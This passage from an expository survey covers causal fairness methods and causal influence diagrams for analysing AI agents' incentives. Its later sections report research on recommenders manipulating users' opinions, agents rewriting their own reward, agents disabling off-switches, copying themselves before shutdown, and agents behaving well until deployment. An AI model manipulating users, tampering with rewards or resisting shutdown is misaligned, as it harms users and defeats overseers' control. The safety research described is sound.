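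They prove that this makes the effect along the path impossible to determine from experiments, by constructing two models that give the same results in every possible experiment but different effects along the path. In terms of the admissions example, their models have a population of three equally common types of people, and $E = 1$ stands for good schooling.

| Type | Model 1: $E$ if $A=0$ | Model 1: $E$ if $A=1$ | Model 2: $E$ if $A=0$ | Model 2: $E$ if $A=1$ |
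|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both models, two thirds of people get good schooling under $A = 0$ and one third under $A = 1$. The test score equals $E$, and the committee rejects an applicant only if schooling and score are both 0 and a fair coin lands tails. Under $A = 0$, it rejects one applicant in six. Suppose $A$ is then changed to 1 along the test path alone. In Model 1, everyone with bad schooling under $A = 0$ would have had good schooling under $A = 1$, so they all score 1 and the committee rejects nobody. In Model 2, type 3 has bad schooling either way, and the committee still rejects one in six. The path therefore has an effect only in Model 1, but no experiment can distinguish the two models, because nobody goes through school in both groups. Silva's correlation $\rho$ between a person's two potential test scores can't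 be measured for the same reason.

A recanting witness is any variable, other than the sensitive attribute, that a chosen path reaches and from which both chosen and unchosen paths lead to the decision. If the background terms are independent, experiments can determine the effect if and only if the graph has no recanting witness, which is easy to check. Avin and colleagues also show that every effect without a recanting witness is equivalent to one that switches off only arrows leaving the sensitive attribute. A modeller can therefore judge those arrows one by one, but judging arrows further along may require a quantity that no data can determine. Linear models are an exception because the effect is a product of coefficients whatever the mixture of types.

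Even the direct effect can be impossible to calculate from observational data if an unmeasured factor influences both a mediator and the decision, as applicants' qualifications may have done at Berkeley.

Some statisticians prefer to avoid these double-valued quantities. *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) gives the example of smoking, which consists of nicotine and smoke. If each acts through a different route, a nicotine patch physically carries out the path-specific intervention. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops this idea into a theory whose claims future randomized trials could test, and proves that it is closely tied to the older theory except where there is a recanting witness. Changing the gender on a form without changing the person's upbringing splits gender in much the same way.

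### Three places to remove the effect

Fairness researchers have tried removing an unfair effect from the training data, from the model during training, and from each person's features at prediction time. They have tested all three approaches on the Adult data set, which records the age, sex, education, marital status and work of about 48,800 people, and whether each earned more than $50,000 a year.

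Zhang, Wu and Wu (2016), in *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, modify training data to reduce discrimination. The user lists "redlining attributes", whose use in the decision can't be justified, such as a postcode in a model of lending. The effect of race along the direct arrow to the loan is direct discrimination, the effect along paths through the postcode is indirect discrimination, and the effect through income counts as explained. If either kind of discrimination exceeds a threshold, the algorithm changes the decision probabilities as little as possible to bring both below it, then generates new training data. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a threshold of five percentage points and marital status as the redlining attribute. In the Adult dataset, they found that sex had a direct effect on income of 2.5 points and an indirect effect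 of 17.5. In Dutch census data from 2001, the direct effect of sex on occupation was 22 points and the indirect effect was almost zero.

When a recanting witness makes the indirect effect unmeasurable, Zhang and colleagues' algorithm deletes arrows into the decision until the problem disappears. Nabi and Shpitser call this "redefining success", because repairing a model one no longer believes guarantees nothing about the world. They would measure the hidden variable, or constrain a larger set of paths whose effect is measurable, if the effects along those paths all have the same sign. *PC-Fairness* (2019) instead calculates bounds on the effect for path-specific counterfactuals. Nabi and Shpitser also object that new applicants still come from the unrepaired world, so a classifier trained on repaired data may treat them unfairly. But Zhang and colleagues tested their classifiers on unrepaired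 data and found that the direct and indirect effects both stayed under the threshold.

Nabi and Shpitser's method fits the model by finding the parameters that make the data most probable while keeping the unfair path-specific effect between two bounds. They express the effect as an odds ratio, where 1 means no effect, and keep it between 0.95 and 1.05 in both of their experiments on real data.

The first experiment predicted reoffending from records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom the commercial risk tool COMPAS had scored. It treated the path through prior convictions as fair and the direct arrow from race as unfair. Without the constraint, the direct effect was 1.3 and accuracy was 67.8%. The constraint reduced accuracy to 66.4%, while deleting race reduced it to 64.0%. The paper also reports a direct effect of 2.1 for COMPAS itself and calls it "severely discriminatory",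 but this is a rough guess, made without COMPAS's formula or all of its inputs. The experiment on the Adult dataset treated the direct arrow from sex and all paths through marital status as unfair. Their effect was 3.16, and removing it reduced accuracy from 82% to 72%.

The drop is large because the constrained model does not use a person's own marital status, education or occupation. These variables carry the unfair influence of sex, so the method averages over them and predicts from sex, age and nationality. Chiappa and Gillam, both at DeepMind, considered this wasteful and proposed correcting the variables instead in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018). Their procedure follows Pearl's steps of abduction, action and prediction, except that the action step sets the sensitive attribute to a baseline value only along the unfair arrows.

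Take an applicant with $A = 1$ and seven years of training, so that $U_T = 1$, and let $A = 0$ be the baseline. The employer's prediction for him depends on which arrows the modeller calls unfair:

| Unfair arrows | Training used | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 7 years | 48 |
| $A \to S$ | 7 years | 45 |
| $A \to T$ | 5 years | 38 |
| both | 5 years | 35 |

He keeps the credit for $U_T$, his one year of training above his group's average, in every row. Averaging over training would discard that credit.

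The correction depends on the accuracy of the equations. If the true relation between sex and a mediator is nonlinear or includes an interaction that the model omits, the missing part ends up in the error term, which then depends on sex and brings back the unfair influence. This would explain Rosenblatt and Witter's later finding that the Level 3 law school predictor, which uses error terms as inputs, still differed between groups. To address this problem, Chiappa and Gillam have a neural network infer hidden variables in place of the error terms, and penalise it during training if those variables depend on sex.

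They first tried this on Berkeley's six departments, after adding a direct bias against women to the records. A predictor using both sex and department was 71.6% accurate, one using department alone was 67.9% accurate, and their corrected predictor was 67.1% accurate. In the German Credit data, which cover 1,000 loan applicants, they removed the direct effect of sex and its effect through savings, housing and current account status, and accuracy stayed at 76%. The test set had only 300 people, so a small loss could have gone unnoticed. In the Adult data, they removed the same kinds of path that Nabi and Shpitser had removed.

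| Adult data | Unfair effect before | Unfair effect after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 2.5 points direct, 17.5 indirect | 2.3 direct, about 4 indirect | – | 80.5% |
| Nabi and Shpitser | odds ratio 3.16 | 0.95 to 1.05 | 82% | 72% |
| Chiappa and Gillam | – | – | 82.7% | 79.4% |

The figures in the last row, which look best, come from a single stage of training, after 15,000 steps. After 20,000 steps, accuracy had fallen to 74%, which Chiappa and Gillam describe as the level of a dummy classifier. By that standard, Nabi and Shpitser's constrained model, at 72%, was no better than a dummy classifier at predicting who earns more. Chiappa and Gillam report how far the hidden variables depend on sex, not how much unfair effect remains, so these figures don't show which method achieves more fairness for a given loss of accuracy.

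### Who labels the paths?

All three methods take the list of unfair paths as an input. Zhang and colleagues let the user choose the paths. Nabi and Shpitser call the choice a "domain specific issue" and treat human intuition as the gold standard. They suggest that gender may fairly influence hiring through a strength test for construction workers, but not for accountants. They add that the number of children an applicant has should not count against her in either job, because women should not be disadvantaged in their careers for having to bear children.

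Such examples are persuasive because their paths are easy to classify. In the Adult dataset, Nabi and Shpitser, and Chiappa and Gillam, both treat the path through marital status as unfair and the paths through education, occupation and working hours as fair. Neither paper argues for this classification, although many people would say that a woman's occupation and hours also reflect unequal treatment. Treating those paths as unfair would change the size of the effect to be removed.

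Law gives a firmer basis for deciding which paths are unfair, but it does not settle the question. The American court's 1996 test changes the employee's race and keeps everything else the same, so it covers only the direct arrow from race to the decision. Zhang and colleagues' idea of indirect discrimination also covers influence through neutral-looking attributes, unless there is a good reason to use them, and someone still has to judge that reason. In affirmative action, the direct influence that the court's test forbids can be considered fair, and an indirect influence unfair. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) describes a college that wants to consider race directly, to help a disadvantaged group, while blocking race's influence through culturally biased tests. Nabi and Shpitser would go further and set a minimum for the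 effect along such approved paths.

In the Berkeley admissions case, the verdict depends on whether the path from gender through department choice is labelled fair. Chiappa and Gillam state without argument that gender's effect along this path "is not unfair", and on their reading there was nothing to correct until they added a bias themselves. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) reaches the opposite verdict because counterfactual fairness counts the path as unfair. The arrow from gender to department may also combine a woman's own interests with the steering that Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell described. A graph can separate the two only if someone has measured a variable that distinguishes them, and even then the department may become a recanting witness. Labelling a path fair also doesn't determine how strongly a trained predictor will use it, a problem addressed in the joint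 papers on fairness and incentives.

### Does everyone lose?

Suppose that people do agree on the labels. Nilforoshan and colleagues argue that a college which then enforces the definition will almost always do worse by its own goals than it could have done. In their example, a college sees each applicant's race and test score and can admit only a fraction $b$ of them. The value of admitting an applicant with features $x$ is

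$$u(x) = P(\text{graduates if admitted} \mid x) + \lambda \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{applicant belongs to the underrepresented group}],$$

where $\lambda \ge 0$ expresses how much a stakeholder cares about diversity. They prove that for almost every distribution of applicants, a policy that satisfies any of the common causal definitions is *strongly Pareto dominated*. This means that every stakeholder in a large class, whatever their $\lambda$, prefers the same alternative policy. In the example, the fair policy produces fewer graduates and also a less diverse class. The result covers counterfactual and path-specific fairness, and a second family of definitions that compare groups among applicants who would have had the same outcome if admitted.

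The loss comes from missed swaps within groups. If a policy admits one member of a group and rejects another who is more likely to graduate, swapping them yields more graduates with the same diversity, and the college can then trade some of the extra graduates for more diversity. Only a policy with a clean cutoff in each group leaves no such swaps. The causal definitions constrain other quantities, so a policy that satisfies one of them will have clean cutoffs only by coincidence. "Almost every" has a technical meaning, which extends to infinite-dimensional spaces the idea that a randomly chosen number is almost never exactly 0.5.

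Nilforoshan and colleagues also prove that counterfactual fairness requires the college in their example to admit everyone with the same probability if a change of race could have given an applicant any test score. An applicant's chance of admission must then equal an average of the chances of everyone in the other group, whichever group she belongs to. For the applicant with the highest chance of all, this is possible only if everyone in the other group has the same chance as she does. Their chances are then also the highest, so the same argument shows that everyone in her own group has that chance too.

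The collapse into a lottery depends on how uncertain the counterfactual is. The employer in the invented example can satisfy counterfactual fairness and still rank applicants by $U_T$, because the equations determine exactly how much training each would have had in the other group. So the collapse happens when a modeller admits ignorance about individuals, and the modeller avoids it by making an assumption that no data can check. The path in Nilforoshan and colleagues' illustration, from race through educational opportunity to test scores, has a similar weakness. Opportunity also affects scores through preparation, which they leave off the path, so opportunity is a recanting witness.

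The theorem about dominated policies assumes less, but it still requires that every admitted student enrols and that the make-up of the class does not affect anyone's chance of graduating. The better alternative policy generally sets different cutoffs by race, which the law may not allow. American colleges have had much less freedom to do this since the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023.

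The number of people also matters. With only two candidates, as in Kusner and colleagues' housing example, neither allocation is better for both total income and the disadvantaged person. A college with thousands of applicants can usually find a set of decisions that improves everything on the list, because it has many more ways to rearrange them.

A more basic reply is that $u(x)$ leaves out some goals. Someone who thinks it wrong to treat a person differently because of her race, whatever the results, has such a goal, and so is not among the stakeholders who all prefer the alternative. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, had already criticised the standard fairness definitions from the opposite position, that only outcomes matter. They acknowledge that this position has its own problems, including deciding whose outcomes count and predicting them. The reply works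 for someone who holds the principle for its own sake, but not for a college that adopted a causal definition because it expected more graduates or a more diverse class.

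## How do causal influence diagrams show what an agent has an incentive to do?

The college in that argument has an objective, and the theorem shows what the college loses by adding a fairness constraint. Safety researchers also start from an objective, but they ask what steps a system will take to maximise it. They use the causal influence diagram, a causal graph in which the modeller marks some nodes as an agent's decisions and others as its utility.

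### From advising people to predicting machines

Influence diagrams come from decision analysis, which helps people choose under uncertainty. In Howard and Matheson's 1984 version, the analyst draws three kinds of node: the client's decision, the quantity the client cares about and the uncertain factors. An arrow from a factor to the decision means that the client will know that factor before choosing. The diagram helps the analyst find the best choice and calculate the value of learning more before choosing, which Howard had defined in 1966. Later researchers devised ways to tell from the graph which known facts the client could ignore, mainly to speed up the calculation.

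In 2019, Everitt and colleagues took influence diagrams, which had been used to advise people on decisions, and used them to predict how AI systems will behave. A company that trains a system has chosen its objective and knows what the system observes, but doesn't know how it will behave. If training produces a good decision-maker, the analysis that tells a person what to do also predicts what the system will do. The system has no reason to use a fact that the person could ignore, and it may try to control a factor that the person would find worth controlling. The prediction also doesn't require a full understanding of the system's internal workings, an advantage that Everitt, Fox and colleagues stress in *Incentives from a causal perspective*.

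Analysing incentives requires more causal information than ordinary influence diagrams contain. In the Oxford doctoral thesis *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) illustrates the difference with a garden sprinkler. An agent decides whether to turn the sprinkler on, and its utility is 1 if the grass is healthy and 0 otherwise. An ordinary influence diagram gives the effect of the decision. With the sprinkler on, the grass is healthy 90% of the time, so expected utility is 0.9. In a causal influence diagram every arrow is causal, so the diagram also gives the effect of intervening on the grass, for instance by transplanting a healthy lawn. A structural causal influence model adds functions and background terms, so it can be used to work out whether a lawn that is healthy now would have been healthy with the sprinkler off.

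In 1995, Heckerman and Shachter raised an objection similar to the one about switching race. They argued that the meaning of Pearl's interventions is sometimes unclear, as with an intervention on somebody's sex, and proposed representing possible interventions as explicit decisions in the diagram. Everitt and colleagues chose Pearl's version, which lets them ask about interventions on any node but leaves them open to the same objection that fairness researchers face.

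### The diagram, the model and the policy

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines a causal influence diagram as a directed acyclic graph with decision nodes, utility nodes and structure nodes. Utility nodes have no outgoing arrows. The parents of a decision $D$, written $\mathrm{Pa}^D$, are the agent's observations. The structural version is a structural causal model without a function for the decision.

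The missing function is the policy $\pi$, a possibly randomised rule for choosing $D$ from the observations. With a policy specified, interventions and counterfactuals work as before. A policy is optimal if it maximises $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}]$, where $\mathcal{U}$ is the sum of the utility nodes.

Their main safety example is a system that recommends posts and earns utility from clicks. Its designers want it to suit each user's interests, but they don't want it to show polarising content that makes users click more predictably. The diagram has five nodes: the user's original opinions $O_1$, a model of those opinions $M$, the posts $D$, the user's opinions after reading the posts $O_2$, and the clicks $C$. The arrows are

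$$O_1 \to M \to D, \qquad O_1 \to O_2 \leftarrow D, \qquad O_2 \to C \leftarrow D.$$

Invented numbers can illustrate these definitions. Half the users prefer sport and half prefer music, and $M$ is correct for 80% of them. The recommender chooses a topic and a tone, calm or inflammatory. Users click on 20 of every 100 calm posts if the topic is their favourite, and on 10 otherwise. An inflammatory tone puts people off, which removes 5 clicks per 100 posts, but it also agitates them, which adds 15. The optimal policy follows $M$ on the topic and always chooses the inflammatory tone. It gets an average of 28 clicks per 100 posts, compared with 18 for the best calm policy.

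### Four questions about the recommender

A variable has *value of information* if observing it before the decision would raise the agent's expected utility. Without $M$, the recommender would have to guess the topic and would average 25 clicks, 3 fewer than with $M$. Observing $O_1$ directly would add another 2. To test for value of information in the graph, we add an arrow from the variable to the decision, if there isn't one already, and check whether the variable is d-separated from every utility node downstream of the decision, given the decision and the other observations. If it is, observing it is useless whatever the functions are. If not, it is a requisite observation, and some choice of functions makes it valuable. Neither $O_1$ nor $M$ is d-separated, so both are requisite. The test doesn't apply to $O_2$ and $C$, because the agent can't observe the results of a decision before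 making it.

The claim that some choice of functions makes a requisite observation valuable needed a separate proof. Two variables that are not d-separated can be dependent, but an observation may change how many clicks the agent expects without changing which posts are best. Everitt and colleagues say that a 1999 proof attempt by Nielsen and Jensen missed this step, and they supply it by constructing, for any graph with a requisite observation, a model in which that observation is valuable.

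A variable $X$ has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to it, meaning that the decision changes, $D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon)$, for some intervention $do(X = x)$ and some values $\varepsilon$ of the background terms. The test is whether there is a directed path from $X$ to $D$ in the *minimal reduction*, the graph that remains after deleting the arrows into the decision from observations that are not requisite. The recommender's graph has no such arrows, and $O_1$ and $M$ both have a directed path to $D$. If a sports fan had preferred music, the model would usually have reflected this and the posts would have been different. The designers want this response, just as they would want an agent to respond to its shutdown button. A response incentive is a cause for concern when the variable is race or gender, as in the paper's other example, a system that predicts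 students' grades.

A variable has *value of control* if the agent could achieve higher expected utility by also choosing the function that determines the variable from its existing direct causes. Shachter and Heckerman describe it as the most a decision-maker should pay a wizard to control the variable. A wizard who made $M$ right about every user would add 2 clicks. A wizard who turned every user into a sports fan would also add 2, because the recommender would never have to guess. The test is whether the minimal reduction contains a directed path from the variable to a utility node, and all four variables have one.

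An *instrumental control incentive* is present when the agent's decision can affect its utility by way of the variable. Let $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ be the utility if $X$ took the value it would have had under decision $d$, while everything else followed from the decision the agent actually made. The incentive is present if, for some observations $\mathrm{pa}^D$ and some $d$, every optimal policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

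$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D\,] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,\mathcal{U} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D\,].$$

In the example, if we keep the inflammatory posts but give users the opinions they would have had after calm ones, the average falls from 28 clicks to 13. This drop is Pearl's natural indirect effect. Fairness researchers use the same quantity to measure the influence of gender through department choice, and here the agent's decision takes the place of gender. The test is whether a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. Only the influenced opinions and the clicks lie on such a path.

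| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Model of opinions | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Influenced opinions | – | no | yes | yes |
| Clicks | – | no | yes | yes |

In a diagram with a single decision, no variable can have both a response incentive and an instrumental control incentive, because the arrows would form a loop. Users' opinions therefore appear twice in the diagram, first as the opinions they arrive with, which the recommender responds to, and then as the opinions they leave with, which it gains from influencing.

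### Paying for predicted clicks

The designers can't stop posts from influencing people, but they can change what earns utility. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for *predicted* clicks, which a separately trained model calculates from the posts and the model of the user's original opinions. Influenced opinions then have no arrow to the utility node, so no path runs from posts through opinions to utility, and the instrumental control incentive on opinions disappears. The incentive on predicted clicks remains, so the recommender still has a reason to find posts that users will like. In the numerical example, the prediction for an inflammatory post is 5 clicks lower than for a calm one because it leaves out the effect of agitating the user, so the optimal policy chooses the calm tone.

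The redesign works only if the prediction model leaves out the agitation. Suppose the company trains it on a log of ordinary use, in which the users who saw inflammatory posts were already agitated by them. Inflammatory posts received 10 more clicks than calm ones in that log, so the model predicts 10 more, and the recommender goes back to choosing them. The diagram would look the same, because the fault is in the function for predicted clicks, not in the arrows. Everitt and colleagues propose training the model to predict how many clicks each post would receive if it were offered individually. Even then, the training data must come from people whose opinions an earlier recommender hasn't shaped, and they could be hard to find on a platform that has been running for years.

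The redesign also has a drawback, because the recommender no longer benefits from learning the user's actual opinions. Predicted clicks depend on the user only through $M$, which the recommender already observes. Given $M$, the user's actual opinions are d-separated from the new utility, so they no longer have value of information. Learning users' real interests would gain the original recommender 2 clicks but would gain the redesigned one nothing, so the company has to keep the model accurate by other means.

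### Control without reach, and influence without gain

The 2019 paper had only two concepts, observation incentives and intervention incentives. These correspond to value of information and value of control, older names that the group later adopted, as Everitt, Carey and colleagues explain in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*. The term "intervention incentive" was misleading as a prediction of behaviour, because a variable can have value of control even when the agent cannot influence it. For example, users' original opinions have value of control, but nothing the recommender shows can change what people thought before they saw it. The 2019 paper recognised this problem and compared such cases to wishing that gravity were weaker. It treated an intervention incentive as a possible goal of the agent only when the variable was downstream of a decision. In 2020 the group built that restriction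 into a new definition, which became the instrumental control incentive.

The new definition also covers cases that value of control misses. Suppose that opinions copy the tone of the posts and that clicks depend only on opinions. The recommender already sets opinions to the best possible value, so direct control over them would add nothing and value of control is zero. But the recommender gets all its clicks by changing opinions, so it has an instrumental control incentive.

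Value of control is still useful as a warning, because designers' diagrams leave out some of the ways an agent can influence a variable. Everitt and colleagues mention a version of the video game Super Mario in which the right sequence of moves makes the game run arbitrary code. An agent could in principle use this to rewrite its own reward, although nobody designing the task would have drawn an arrow from the moves to the reward mechanism. A variable with value of control is therefore worth protecting even if the agent appears unable to influence it.

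Instrumental control incentives also leave out side effects. The redesigned system still has an arrow from posts to influenced opinions. If users with their original opinions had liked inflammatory posts slightly more than calm ones, the recommender would have shown inflammatory posts and agitated everybody, even though it gained nothing from the agitation. The group listed such side effects as an open problem. Carey's thesis addresses them with a third concept, the *impact incentive*, which he and his co-authors also added to a longer version of the 2021 paper. It covers an agent's influence on a variable, whether that influence helps the agent obtain utility or is only a by-product. The difference hardly matters to somebody whose opinions the posts have changed. But almost anything an agent does has by-products, so removing every impact incentive would leave very few useful systems. Someone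 has to decide which effects matter, much as fairness researchers have to decide which paths are unfair.

Intention is a narrower concept, which Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues modelled with influence diagrams in 2015. An agent may have an instrumental control incentive even if it would have made the same decision without it. For example, if inflammatory posts were more popular even with calm users, the recommender would choose them even without the extra clicks from agitation. Everitt and colleagues consider intention more refined because it picks out only the variables that determine what the optimal policy does, but they think its definition has yet to be properly formalised.

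### Do trained systems behave optimally?

All four definitions concern optimal policies, which training rarely produces. The 2019 paper concedes that perfect rationality is "almost always unrealistic", but defends it as the limit that increasingly intelligent systems approach. This defence is reasonable if greater ability brings a system closer to maximising the objective its designers wrote down, which a sceptic can doubt. For example, a recommender might be trained only in sessions too short for opinions to change. One policy might seek as many clicks as possible, and another might seek posts that suit the user's original opinions. Both would earn the same reward, so training could not favour either. In longer sessions the two policies would behave differently, and a diagram of the training objective would predict only the first policy's behaviour.

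There is experimental evidence that the learning method matters as well as the objective. In *How RL Agents Behave when their Actions are Modified* (2021), Langlois and Everitt studied agents that learn from rewards while a person sometimes interrupts them or overrides their actions. An agent could avoid interruptions by disabling its off-switch, or by obscuring its policy so that the person has no reason to intervene. Everitt and colleagues summarise the results for four methods:

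| Learning method | What it takes into account | Disables the off-switch? | Obscures its policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box optimisation, such as evolutionary strategies | every effect of interruption | yes | yes |
| Empirical SARSA | interruption of later actions but not of the current one | yes | no |
| Virtual SARSA | no interruption; it assumes its own next choice will be carried out | no | no |
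| Q-learning | no interruption; it assumes the next action will be the best one | no | no |

They confirmed these predictions in gridworlds, which are small simulated environments. In one, an agent had to behave well in a simulation before its designers would deploy it. The black-box optimisers behaved well until deployment and badly afterwards.

A diagram of the environment and the reward is therefore not enough to predict what an agent will learn to do. The group also includes the learning method in the diagram. They draw the whole policy as the decision and leave out the causal arrows that the method ignores. The tests then correctly predict each method's behaviour. This works well for methods with a simple update rule, but it would be much harder for a large language model trained in several stages with different objectives. Even a correct diagram of the method would not show which of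 two equally rewarded policies the system had learned.

But the proof that an instrumental control incentive requires a path holds for every policy, not only optimal ones. If no path leads from the posts through opinions to utility, no recommender can gain utility by changing opinions, however well it has learned. Designers who remove an incentive can therefore rely on a firmer result than researchers who predict that an agent will act on one. The corresponding result for response incentives is weaker. When a variable has no response incentive, at least one optimal policy ignores it, but training may find another optimal policy that responds to it.

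Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent's incentives depend on its beliefs as well as on the facts. A recommender that has never learned that posts change opinions will not try to change opinions, even if the diagram shows an incentive to do so. This analysis also depends on the agent reasoning causally about its decisions, which not every agent does.

### Repeated decisions

The 2021 results cover a single decision, which is enough for a classifier or for the choice of a whole policy that an agent then follows. A recommender that serves the same person for a year could be treated as a single choice of policy, but everything that happens during the year would then be downstream of that choice. One could no longer ask how the system responds in June to opinions it helped create in May. Another option is to fix the agent's later policies in advance and analyse only its first choice.

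Shutdown illustrates why the timing matters. An agent with a response incentive on its shutdown button may still act early to influence whether anybody presses it. It may also copy itself beforehand, so that it keeps affecting the world after it appears to have stopped. Carey models these possibilities as "shutdown games" and proves that an agent will not harm its overseer if it is obedient and cautious and the overseer is vigilant. Obedience alone is not enough, and the agent's designers don't control whether the overseer is vigilant.

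The theory for diagrams with several decisions was also incomplete when Carey wrote. If an agent forgets information relevant to its later choices, the existing tests might miss some useless observations that a stronger test could rule out. Carey proves that in one class of such diagrams, the observations the tests can't rule out can be useful.

The arrows in a causal diagram are also fixed in advance, so the diagram can't easily represent cases in which one event determines which later influences exist. For example, if a user closes her account, later posts no longer reach her. Decision trees can represent this by giving each outcome its own branch, but they are less compact and have no simple graph to test.

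### When is an incentive strong enough to matter?

The tests don't measure how strong an incentive is. An incentive worth 15 clicks looks the same in the graph as one worth a thousandth of a click, and Everitt and colleagues accept that their results can't compare them. The graph can also permit an incentive that doesn't exist given the actual numbers. Meek proved in 1995 that when a graph allows two variables to be dependent, they are dependent under almost every probability distribution, and the 2019 paper suggests that this result could probably be adapted to incentives.

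For value of information, at least, this seems too optimistic. Suppose that 90% of the recommender's users, rather than half, prefer sport, and that $M$ is still right about 80% of each group. Then 69% of the users it labels as music fans actually prefer sport. The optimal policy therefore shows sport to everybody, so $M$ has neither value of information nor a response incentive, although the graph permits both. Small changes in the percentages don't change this, so the exception is not a rare coincidence of the kind that Meek's theorem sets aside. A designer who finds that a graph permits an incentive still needs at least rough numbers to tell whether the agent has it.

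## What did the joint papers on fairness and incentives prove?

Even a system that only makes predictions has an objective, which is accuracy. If a diagram treats the prediction as the decision and its accuracy as the utility, the tests for incentives can show whether training rewards the use of race or gender. The researchers who developed these tests applied them to fairness from the start. They proved when the best possible predictor has to be counterfactually unfair, and when it can be more unfair than the data it learned from. The remedies they drew from the two results can work against each other.

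### Two universities with the same path

On the usual reading of the Berkeley case, the university did not discriminate, because gender influenced admission only through department choice. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues pointed out that this reading makes an assumption about why the university used department choice. It may have done so only to fit the right number of students into each department, but it could also have done so to admit fewer women, by lowering the admission rate wherever many women applied. The path from gender to admission is the same in both cases, so someone who labels paths has to call it fair in one and unfair in the other for a reason that isn't in the graph.

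Everitt and colleagues add each university's goals to the diagram. Both universities want students who perform well, and both see only the department choice. One also wants to fill its departments to the right size, so its utility depends on department choice, while the other wants to bias the student body towards men, so its utility depends on gender itself. Everitt and colleagues then ask whether gender has value of information or, in the 2019 terminology, whether there is an observation incentive for it.

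At the university that fills departments, department choice blocks the only route from gender to utility, so learning an applicant's gender would not help. The route stays open at the other university, which would therefore benefit from knowing each applicant's gender and can use department choice to guess it. With Berkeley's figures the guess would often be right, since 88% of applicants to department A were men, compared with 33% of applicants to department E. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the second university may be guilty of disparate treatment, the legal term for treating people differently because of a sensitive attribute.

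Everitt and colleagues offer this as an alternative to labelling paths. An analyst checks whether the decision-maker gains by inferring gender from department choice, and doesn't have to decide whether influence through department choice is acceptable in general. This is close to Prince and Schwarcz's idea that a proxy is a feature that predicts well because of its association with the protected characteristic. Everitt and colleagues accept that an outsider may be unable to find out a university's real objective, and that finding it out is about as hard as labelling the path. The approach suits machine learning better, because a developer knows what objective a system optimises and what it observes.

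The test detects a reason to infer gender but doesn't distinguish good reasons from bad ones. A university that wanted equal numbers of men and women would have the same diagram as one that wanted fewer women, because the arrow from gender to utility doesn't show which outcome the university prefers. The test also covers only the admission decision, so it clears the university that fills its departments even if women avoided some of them because of how those departments had treated women.

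*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) proposed a combined test, which finds an incentive for unfairness only if the same attribute has both value of information and a response incentive. In the paper's example, a system predicts car accidents from a driver's address and marital status. Age influences accidents but neither of the inputs, so adding age as an input would improve the predictions, but the system can't currently respond to it. Race influences address, so the system responds to race, but adding race as an input would not improve predictions already based on address. Marital status has neither value of information nor a response incentive, so no attribute has both and the system passes the test.

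This seems too lenient. In the example, address influences how many accidents are recorded but not how many happen. Drivers of one race could therefore get worse predictions because they live where more accidents are recorded, and the combined test would not flag this.

### When every optimal predictor is unfair

The same group's next paper relied on response incentives alone. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues proved that in a model with a single decision, all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to a sensitive attribute if and only if the attribute has a response incentive. (Carey and colleagues had already proved the same thing in a different form, that a counterfactually fair optimal policy exists if and only if there is no response incentive.)

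Counterfactual fairness and response incentives both concern whether a decision changes when an attribute does, but counterfactual fairness compares probabilities, while a response incentive concerns the decision in each individual case. Suppose two predictions are equally good for an applicant and the predictor tosses a coin to choose between them. If changing her race swapped the predictions assigned to heads and tails, her prediction would change, but each prediction would still have a probability of one half. The predictor would respond to race and still be counterfactually fair.

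One direction of the proof is short. If the attribute has no response incentive, then under some optimal policy the decision in any given case would be the same whatever the attribute was. The probabilities of the decisions therefore can't change with the attribute either, so the policy is counterfactually fair.

For the other direction, take an optimal policy that is counterfactually fair but may toss coins.

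1. For each set of observations, list the decisions that the policy makes with positive probability. Changing the attribute can't add a decision to the list or remove one, because the probability of that decision would then differ between the two cases.
2. Define a new policy that always makes the first decision on the list, in some fixed order. It is still optimal, since an optimal policy gives positive probability only to decisions that are among the best.
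3. The list is the same after a change in the attribute, so its first item is too. The new policy never responds to the attribute, and therefore the attribute has no response incentive.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and their high school. Race influences which school a student attends, the school influences the quality of her education, and her education influences her grades. Gender influences none of these. Both race and gender have a chain of arrows leading to the prediction, so Kusner and colleagues' lemma can't rule out unfairness by either. Under the theorem, however, gender isn't a requisite observation, because it doesn't help predict grades once the school is known. The test therefore deletes the arrow from gender to the prediction. The school is requisite, so the path from race through school to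 the prediction remains, and training can reward unfairness by race but not by gender.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that students from one school average 70 marks and students from another average 60. Suppose also that 80% of one racial group and 20% of another, equally large group attend the stronger school. A predictor that minimises squared error predicts 70 for everyone from the stronger school and 60 for everyone from the weaker one. In the disadvantaged group, at least three quarters of the students at the weaker school would have attended the stronger one had their race been different, and the predictor would have predicted 10 more marks for them.

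Everitt and colleagues propose withholding the high school from the predictor, which removes the path. Gender is then the only input left in their diagram, and it carries no information about grades, so the best predictor gives every applicant the same 65. This is perfectly fair but useless for admissions. A real university would have other inputs, but race influences many of those as well. A predictor like the one Kusner and colleagues built would keep more information, because it would use the part of a student's record that race doesn't explain. The developer would then have to impose fairness as a constraint and trust the equations behind it, whereas withholding an input requires only the graph.

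The theorem also can't distinguish between the two universities in the Berkeley example. Department choice is useful to both, and gender influences department choice, so both diagrams permit a response incentive on gender. Counterfactual fairness doesn't depend on what the university wants. Everitt and colleagues left a version for path-specific effects to future work.

### A gap that training adds

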